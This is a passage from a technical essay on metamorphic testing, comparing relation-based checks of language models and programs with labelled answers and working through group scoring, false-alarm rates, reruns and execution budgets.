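Liu, Kuo and colleagues acknowledge this explanation. An Enlarged arm, in which the oracle also judges the follow-ups, would have measured the effect directly, but the experiment doesn't include one.

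The relations also exposed three real bugs before anyone had planted artificial ones. Two of the five programs came from published code that was already wrong. In the knapsack program, one line used the items' weights instead of their profits, and 11 of the 27 relations for that program revealed the error.

### Relations against labelled answers

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, compared relations with labels. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. A typical relation is that a paraphrase should get the same answer. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old, on four tasks, such as answering questions about a text or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

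They checked 561,267 pairs of source and follow-up inputs. On average, 18% of pairs violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes, and rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The source inputs came from datasets with labelled answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was right:

| | Relation holds | Relation fails |
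|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They also put the violation rate at about 21% instead of 18%, because some of the published figures don't agree with one another.)

Checks against labels failed in about 37% of cases, and checks of relations failed in about 21%. Cho and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary because only the relation failed in 11% of all pairs. Some of those failures were false alarms.

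The comparison also checks only half of the outputs against labels. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a text which says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. GPT-4o was asked what features glaciers form, which the text doesn't say, and it correctly answered "unknown". With some extra spaces in the input, it answered "cirque". The relation exposes this error, but comparing the source answer with its label doesn't. Since extra spaces don't change the right answer, comparing the follow-up answer with the same label would have exposed the error too.

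The same reasoning works whenever a relation requires identical answers and the answers come from a fixed list. If the source answer matches the label, a follow-up answer that differs from the source answer also differs from the label. Most of the relations require identical answers, so an Enlarged arm that reused the labels would have caught much of the 11% without new labelling, though only on text that already has labels.

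The experimenters examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be faults. They took three from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations had no more influence than one with a handful. The precision across all violations could therefore be quite different from 62%. According to the *LLMORPH* paper, the share of false alarms varied by relation and task from 0% to 70%.

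Many false alarms came from follow-up inputs that differed too much from the originals. One relation requires the same answer despite a misspelling, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people would recognize. Other false alarms came from how the software compared answers. For instance, it treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers.

Chance also affected the results. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing pairs nine times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and about 38% failed five times or fewer. They didn't rerun the pairs that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed if run again. In a four-arm trial, Enlarged, Pairs and Groups are at least subject to the same random variation, because they check the same outputs.

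### Scoring a group of labelled questions

Some benchmarks for AI models give credit only when a model answers every question in a group of related questions correctly. This can produce a far lower score than ordinary accuracy from the same answers, so group scoring can seem to find errors that scoring each question separately misses.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built groups of this kind for ten datasets. A *contrast set* consists of small changes to a test question that usually change the right answer. For example, a statement that two similar dogs face each other in a picture may be true, but changing "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every version right. Because the right answer usually changes, a model can't pass by ignoring the change, as it could with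 an invariance check. Experts wrote the changes by hand, and one person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week.

Newer benchmarks vary the scoring. *MMEvalPro* (2024), which asks about images, requires right answers to the original question and two more, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which asks about aerial video in visible light and infrared, includes a strict score that requires every answer in a group to be right. Its main score gives partial credit by squaring the share of right answers, so three out of four earns 0.56. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) uses the same formula for many of its groups of four.

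Suppose that a model answers 400 questions in 100 groups of four and gets 90% right. The scores for the groups depend on where the 40 errors fall:

| Where the errors fall | Accuracy per question | Squared score | Every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 40 groups | 90% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Independently of one another | 90% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Four in each of 10 groups | 90% | 90% | 90% |

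The 65.6% is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. In every row, 40 answers are wrong according to the answer key. A group can fail only if it contains at least one of these answers, which item scoring has already counted. The fall from 90% to 65.6% therefore reflects how the errors are spread across groups, not additional errors.

Scoring related questions together can distinguish models that have the same accuracy on individual questions. Suppose yes-or-no questions come in pairs with opposite answers, and three models each have 50% accuracy. A model that ignores the difference between the questions and answers yes to both never gets a whole pair right. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average, and one that understands half the pairs but has the other half backwards gets half of them right.

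Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this into a measure. If a model gives *a* right answers on *n* pairs, the number of complete pairs is at most *a*/2, rounded down, and at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative). Between those limits, the number of ways to get exactly *c* complete pairs is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The formula chooses the complete pairs, then the pairs with one right answer, then which of the two answers is right in each. *Relative consistency* is the share of all possible arrangements with no more complete pairs than the model achieved.

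On the contrast sets, the measure separates two models that score almost the same on pairs. A model that parses sentences got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs, and a reading-comprehension model did so in 17.6%. But the parser was right on 55.3% of single questions and the reading model on only 40.1%. If their errors were independent, they would get both versions right in about 31% and 16% of pairs, respectively. The parser's relative consistency is close to 0%, and the reading model's is 97.8%. The parser must often have got one version right and the other wrong, as happens when a model misses the change between them.

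Johnson and Marasović point out that their calculation treats all questions as equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others, errors will cluster in them, and that alone will make a model look consistent.

A group can also cast doubt on a right answer. *MMEvalPro* reports how often a model answers the original question correctly but fails one of the two questions it depends on. Such a model may have guessed. That evidence, though, comes from asking two more questions, which is the step from Originals to Enlarged. Similarly, *Video-MME-v2* gives no credit for right answers after the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, but the score for single questions already shows that mistake.

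### Which arms the studies include

None of the studies in the table below has all four arms. Only the two experiments on ordinary programs give both sides the same number of executions. No study measures what judging three outputs adds to comparing two. The joint checks in the SMART steering tests and the MORTAR dialogue tests count as Pairs here.

MORTAR comes closest to a full trial for language models, because it puts the same answers through single-answer and joint checks.

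| Study | Originals | Enlarged | Pairs | Groups | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations against assertions | No | Yes, with assertions | Yes | A few, mixed with pairs | Yes, planted bugs |
| Relations against a full oracle | Yes | No | Yes | Not reported separately | Yes, planted bugs |
| LLMORPH | Yes, with labels | No | Yes | No | Sample of 967 |
| Contrast sets | Yes, with labels | Yes, with labels | No | Yes, but only as a score | Yes, by the labels |
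| SMART (steering) | No | No | Yes, between follow-ups | No | No |
| MORTAR (dialogue) | Yes, with reference answers | Yes, with reference answers | Yes | No | Sample of 120 per method |

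## Counting the cost: executions, false alarms and diagnosis

Giving both methods the same number of executions makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't account for all the work. Testers also have to inspect the alarms, discard the false ones and work out which output in each group was wrong. Longer groups allow more comparisons per execution, but they also produce more false alarms and leave more outputs that could be wrong when a relation fails.

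### How many runs a group takes

If each of s source inputs has k follow-ups, the system runs

s × (k + 1)

times. Each group then allows k comparisons between the source output and a follow-up output, and another k(k − 1)/2 among the follow-ups themselves. Comparing the follow-ups with each other takes no further runs.

The first steering series in SMART had 5,615 images and nine positions for the pasted car, which makes 5,615 × 10 = 56,150 runs. Nine follow-ups form 36 pairs, so the same runs allow 202,140 comparisons between follow-ups. (Luu and colleagues used only eight of the 36, those with the centred car.)

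Relations that start from the same source input can share its output. With s source inputs, and k₁ follow-ups per source input for the first relation, k₂ for the second and so on, the total is s × (1 + k₁ + k₂ + …) executions. Cho and colleagues checked 561,267 pairs, and running both inputs for every pair would take about 1.12 million executions. If all the relations for a task used the same 1,000 source inputs, storing the source outputs would reduce this to about 573,000. But when answers vary from run to run, one unlucky source output can make many relations fail at once.

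Counting executions also leaves out other calls to a model. Cho and colleagues' tool makes two to three calls per source input, and for some relations a language model writes the follow-up. If a language model also decides whether two answers agree, every comparison needs a call. Comparing every pair among nine follow-ups then takes 36 calls, more than three times the ten runs that produced the outputs.

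Executions also differ in how much computation they need, because a chatbot's model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each of ten turns adds 200 tokens (pieces of words), the model processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens instead of 2,000, unless the software stores earlier results.

### Thirty-six chances of a false alarm

Suppose that each comparison raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the 36 comparisons for an image are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

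1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30

so about 1,700 of the 5,615 images would raise one even if the system did nothing wrong.

Comparisons that share outputs aren't independent. One odd output among nine can make eight comparisons fail. In the extreme case, all false alarms come from such outputs, and each output needs to be odd only 0.5% of the time to give the same 1% per comparison. About 250 images then raise false alarms, with about eight alarms each. The average total is still about 2,020, the same as if the comparisons were independent. Sorting the alarms by image before inspecting them therefore saves work.

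Precision also depends on how many real faults there are to find. If the same comparisons reveal 2,020 real violations, precision is 50%. After the developers fix nine tenths of those, the same check has a precision of 9%.

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% per image, a tester has to reduce it to about 0.028% per comparison (1% divided by 36). If the harmless differences between outputs follow a normal distribution, this requires a tolerance about 1.4 times as wide as a single comparison would need, and the test misses real faults that fall between the two limits. Unnecessary comparisons therefore make the test less sensitive, even when they need no extra runs. Testers usually do better to choose the few comparisons that matter before looking at the outputs.

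When each comparison is a statistical test on repeated runs, testers can use standard corrections. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two. Holm's method compares the smallest of 36 p-values with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it reports, which suits a tester who will inspect them all. The library corrects for every comparison between models, including those a user might rather leave out of the report.

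### Where false alarms come from

In the sample Cho and colleagues inspected, false alarms most often occurred because the follow-up input had changed too much, like the misspelt "capital", or too little for a relation that expects a different answer. Some relations also suit only some tasks. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings shouldn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its positivity score. Testers can reduce these false alarms by checking follow-ups before running them and by restricting each relation to the inputs it fits.

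*Bug or not Bug?* looks for such restrictions automatically. Its example is a calculator that adds, subtracts and multiplies, tested on 100 random pairs of digits. One relation requires the result to increase when both numbers are multiplied by the same constant above 1. For addition, this failed in 1% of cases, when both numbers were 0. For multiplication it failed in 11%, whenever either number was 0. For subtraction, a program that searches the test log for rules found that the relation fails whenever the first number is smaller than the second. (2 − 5 is −3, and doubling both numbers gives −6.)

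The method learns these exceptions from the program under test. It treats a relation that fails every time as one that doesn't apply, so a bug that breaks a relation on every input could pass as an exception. A person looks for obvious faults first, which helps with a calculator but may not help with a program whose correct outputs nobody knows.

False alarms also arise when software compares the outputs, especially if they are free text. Cho and colleagues inspected a trial sample and set their similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the real faults in it, accepting the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms. Even so, 31% of the false alarms in question answering came from failing to recognize that two answers meant the same thing. In relation extraction, where the model names the relation between two things in a text, 24% of the false alarms arose because more than one answer was right, as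 when Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

For numerical outputs, a tester can set the tolerance by measuring harmless differences. The tester might collect 1,000 pairs of inputs that people have confirmed should get the same output, then pick a tolerance that 99% of the pairs pass. For the 0.028% rate above, 1,000 pairs are too few, because only about one harmless difference in 3,600 should exceed the tolerance. The pairs must also be free of faults, because faults would widen the tolerance and hide others like them.

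#### Variation between runs of the same prompt

As with the résumés, a tester can measure how often chance alone breaks a relation by running each source input twice and applying the same check to the two outputs. This baseline raises the total to s × (k + 2) executions.

Suppose that 6% of 1,000 repeated prompts get a different answer the second time, and that 8% of 1,000 paraphrases get a different answer from their source. Most of the 80 violations may be due to chance. The difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is uncertain whether paraphrasing has any effect. With 4,000 prompts of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the same difference would be fairly convincing.

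Rerunning only the violations seems cheaper, but the cost soon adds up. The nine reruns of 99,099 failing pairs by Cho and colleagues came to 891,891 further checks, more than in the original experiment. For the violations that they had also inspected by hand, the results were:

| Type of violation | Share that failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real fault | 21% |
| False alarm from a bad follow-up input | 46% |
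| False alarm from comparing outputs | 0–11%, depending on the kind |
| All false alarms | 23% |

Keeping only the violations that appeared in every run would have discarded about four fifths of the real faults, because a real fault may appear in only some runs, such as six out of ten. Precision would have been roughly 60%, slightly below the original 62%. Rerunning removes most of the false alarms that come from comparing outputs, but not those caused by a misspelt word that no one can read, since the word is the same in every run.

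Repeated runs are more useful for comparing the two sets of answers as a whole. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* does this for image models whose training starts from random values. It combines seven relations with statistical tests, so testers needn't fix the random starting values to get repeatable results. If each run includes retraining the model, though, repetition takes far more computation than asking a chatbot the same question twice.

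### Which output was wrong

When a group of ten outputs contains a violation, any of the ten could be wrong. One way to narrow them down is to count how many violations involve each output. This works well when all the outputs should agree. If nine wordings of a question give 1932 and one gives 1934, nine violations involve the odd answer and only one involves each of the others. The majority may still be wrong. A failing pair has no majority, so it needs at least one more follow-up before counting can help.

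In the ring-road example, counting the failures each answer takes part in makes correct answers look faulty. The 20 trips between the five towns allow 60 checks of the three-town relation, one for each trip and each possible stop on the way, and eight of them fail. The correct answers for A to C, 10 km, and for B to D each take part in three failures, while the wrong answer for A to B, 120 km, takes part in only one. The correct short distances turn up in many failures because they expose the wrong long ones.

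A per-input check that the roads in each route exist helps show which of the three distances is wrong. When the relation fails, either the direct distance is too long or one of the other two is too short. But each answer is the length of a route that exists on the map, so it can't be shorter than the shortest route. The direct distance must therefore be the wrong one in all eight failures, although the road check alone exposed none of these errors.

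Where no such check exists, a person can label the failing groups. Cho and colleagues recommend this to reduce labelling, since people need to look only at inputs where the model has broken a relation. In their experiment, though, labelling only the failing pairs would have found about 27% of the wrong source answers. The rest were in pairs where the relation held, usually because the follow-up answer was wrong too.

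In a system with several components, relations for each component can narrow the search for a fault. *Composite Metamorphic Relations for Integration Testing* (Iakusheva and Khritankov, 2023) illustrates this with software that adjusts a picture and passes it to a cat detector and a dog detector. After the tester adds a cat to the picture, the cat detector should find one more cat and the dog detector the same dogs as before. If only the cat relation fails, the error is in the cat detector or in the adjustment before it, and a separate relation for the adjustment helps to decide which. The tester has to record each component's output, but doesn't have to run the whole system again.

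Researchers applied the method to a set of genetic analysis tools that compare tumours with normal tissue. Adding mutations to a simulated genome should never make the tools lose a mutation they had already found. But the simulated data often broke relations like this one because it imitated the gaps and noise of real sequencing, so a failed test may come from the data even if every tool works properly.

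Knowing which of a language model's answers is wrong still doesn't show what to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* suggests changes around the model, such as a better prompt, a guardrail or an output filter. In ordinary software, a hundred violations may come from one bug or from twenty. According to *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025), nobody has a general way to tell which failing tests expose distinct bugs when the only symptom is an incorrect output. Developers learn the number of bugs only after they have fixed them.

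### Spending less

#### Combining relations

A tester can save runs by applying two relations one after the other and checking only the final result. For the sine function, sin(180° − x) = sin(x) and sin(−x) = −sin(x). Testing both on one source angle takes three executions. Combining them gives

sin(x − 180°) = −sin(x)

which takes two. With 30 executions, the tester can try 15 angles instead of ten.

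The combined relation can miss faults that the separate relations catch. Suppose a programmer writes cosine instead of sine. At 30° the program returns 0.87. The first relation then requires 0.87 at 150°, and the second requires −0.87 at −30°. The program returns −0.87 and 0.87, so both relations expose the mistake. But the combined relation requires −0.87 at −150°, and the program returns that value. The two errors cancel out at every angle.

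Earlier experiments had shown that combining relations can reduce fault detection. In a 2021 paper at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE, Qiu, Zheng and colleagues identified properties of the separate relations that rule out such a loss, such as whether different inputs always lead to different follow-ups. They say that a tester can check these properties easily. Every mapping in the sine example gives different follow-ups for different inputs, but the combined relation still misses the cosine program. Their guarantee must therefore involve further conditions or a broader measure of fault detection, and a tester shouldn't assume that it covers every individual fault.

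#### Running the most productive relations first

When developers release a new version of a program, the results from the previous version show which relations tend to find faults. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021), in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, start with the relation that revealed the most faults in the old version, then choose the one that revealed the most of the remaining faults. If relation A catches faults 1 to 6, B catches 1 to 5 and C catches only 7 and 8, C runs second because B would find nothing new.

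They tested this on three open-source programs, using one set of planted faults to choose the order and another, from a different tool, to evaluate it. Compared with a random order, the average time to detect a fault fell by up to 68%. For some programs, the number of relations worth running fell from eight to four. Both figures are the best results, not averages, but the order was close to the best possible one. Ranking relations by how much of the program's code they ran was less effective.

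Ordering the relations takes almost no computation if a record of past faults exists. Without one, testers have to plant faults and run the relations on every faulty copy, which can easily take more work than the ordering saves. The relations at the end of the list may also be the only ones that can catch a new kind of fault.

A tester might prefer to find the smallest set of relations that catches every recorded fault. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* proves that this is as hard as the set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Repeatedly choosing the relation that catches the most remaining faults gives a set at most 1 + ln q times as large as the smallest, where q is the number of faults. For 100 faults, that allows up to 5.6 times the minimum, although the set is often much smaller. According to the study, keeping just one example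 of each type of fault is safe only if every relation that catches the example also catches the other faults it represents.

#### Using fewer source inputs

One source input can lead to a huge number of follow-ups. In *AIM*, Bayati Chaleshtari, Marquer and colleagues (2024) describe a security relation for which the test tries to reach forbidden files from every page a user visits, using several possible file paths. On Jenkins, 160 source inputs led to more than 200,000 follow-up inputs, an average of over 1,250 per source. The test took about 12 days on one computer.

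Their method sorts the source inputs into clusters with similar security properties, then searches for the selection that covers every cluster in the least testing time. It can't measure how long each input takes without running it, so it estimates the time from the number of actions the relation would carry out. Testing time fell by 84% on Jenkins and 82% on Joomla, and the tests detected the same vulnerabilities as before. Those vulnerabilities were already documented, so the experiment can't show whether the discarded inputs would have exposed an unknown one.

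#### Spreading the source inputs

Without adding runs, a tester can choose more varied source inputs. Zhou and colleagues' PSALM method divides the possible inputs into parts and samples each in proportion to its size. Suppose a budget allows six groups of the five-run sine relation, each with two source angles. If the tester divides the possible angles into ranges of 90, 90 and 180 degrees, they draw three, three and six source angles from those ranges.

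They prove that exact proportional sampling is never worse than random choice, however the tester divides the inputs. In their experiment with eight programs and 184 planted faults, sampling source inputs this way improved the chance of detection for 47% of the faults and reduced it for 6%. The averages for the programs varied widely:

| Program | Random choice | PSALM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
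| Checks whether two dates are the same day | 6.3% | 27.9% | +341% |
| Computes income tax | 7.7% | 25.8% | +236% |
| Draws the region around a line | 42.8% | 73.2% | +71% |
| Computes a mortgage rate | 90.0% | 91.2% | +1.4% |
| Combines two lists of numbers | 89.7% | 87.5% | −2.4% |

The results for the other three programs changed by less than 1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to rounding, since a tester can't draw 2.5 angles from a range.

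Rounding probably explains the largest gains too. Exact proportional sampling finds as many fault-revealing inputs on average as random choice does, and only spreads them more evenly. By the formulas for the two methods, this can raise the chance of finding at least one by no more than about 58%, which is too little to explain the three largest gains. Those most likely arise because PSALM gives every part at least one test, however small, so a rare kind of input gets much more than its proportional share. The more useful lesson for a tester may be to include every distinct kind of input at least once, even if it is rare.

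Sampling whole groups instead of source inputs raised the chance of detection for the income tax program to 44.4%. For the date program, the chance was only 6.3%, about the same as random choice. Neither way of sampling is always better, so the choice may depend on the program.

### Ten related results can be worth fewer than two

Outputs within a group tend to succeed or fail together because they share a road, a text or a question. A thousand outputs in groups of ten therefore give a less precise estimate of how often a system fails than a thousand unrelated outputs do.

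If each of n results has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1))

The second factor is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from survey statistics. For ten results with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The variance of their mean is 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent, so the ten results estimate the mean about as precisely as 1.8 independent ones.

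Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and the questions come in 100 groups of ten with that correlation. Treating the questions as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 5.8. An apparent improvement from 80% to 84% might therefore well be due to chance.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the effect from the data. The calculation adds the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. The whole group counts as one observation if its results always agree, and the correction disappears if they are unrelated. *evalci* uses another method, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the results and measures how much the average varies. Ten runs of the same prompt also form a group, because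 they test only one question.

These corrections need many groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that the usual clustered intervals are unreliable for small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model that includes the groups does better. The groups used in the correction may also need to be larger than metamorphic groups, as with the nearly identical neighbouring images in the steering tests.

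Correlation between results makes the effect of a change easier to measure. The difference between a source result and a follow-up result has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). When the correlation ρ is 0.5, the variance is half that for two unrelated inputs, so a tester needs half as many pairs to measure the effect equally well. Groups are therefore an efficient way to find out whether a car's colour or an applicant's name makes a difference, although they are poorly suited to estimating how often a system fails overall.

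### A budget of 3,000 executions

A tester with 3,000 executions can run 1,500 pairs, 300 groups of ten, or groups of a size in between. The best choice depends on how easily a follow-up input triggers the fault.

Suppose the fault can occur in one road scene in 500. In one version, each follow-up for such a scene triggers it half the time. In another, it occurs only when the pasted car is in one particular position out of nine. The table gives the chance of triggering each version at least once, assuming the check catches the fault whenever it occurs. The margin of error is for the share of wrong outputs, if about 20% are wrong and the correlation within groups is 0.5. The last column assumes the tester compares every pair of outputs in a group, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

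| Follow-ups per source | Source inputs | Margin of error (points) | Finds the easily triggered fault | Finds the one-position fault | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1.8 | 78% | 28% | 15 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 78% | 36% | 30 |
| 4 | 600 | 2.5 | 68% | 41% | 60 |
| 9 | 300 | 3.4 | 45% | 45% | 135 |

Adding source inputs works better than lengthening groups for a fault that almost any follow-up can trigger, because further follow-ups in the same scene mostly repeat what the first one showed. Longer groups are better for the one-position fault, because a single follow-up usually misses the position that matters. But they produce nine times as many false alarms as pairs. If each alarm takes ten minutes to inspect, inspection takes 22.5 hours instead of 2.5.

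A tester who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can begin with pairs and lengthen only some. For example, out of 3,000 executions, 1,200 pairs use 2,400 and leave 600. If 3% of the pairs fail, rerunning both inputs of those 36 pairs five times takes 360 executions and shows which failures are stable. The remaining 240 can cover the other eight positions in 30 scenes, which shows how far each problem extends.

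This plan follows up only pairs that fail, so it can't find a contradiction that no single pair reveals. To look for circles in a judge's preferences, the tester has to compare answers in threes from the start. Each set of three takes three executions, so the same budget covers 1,000 sets. If the tester presents every pair in both orders, each set takes six executions and the budget covers 500 sets.
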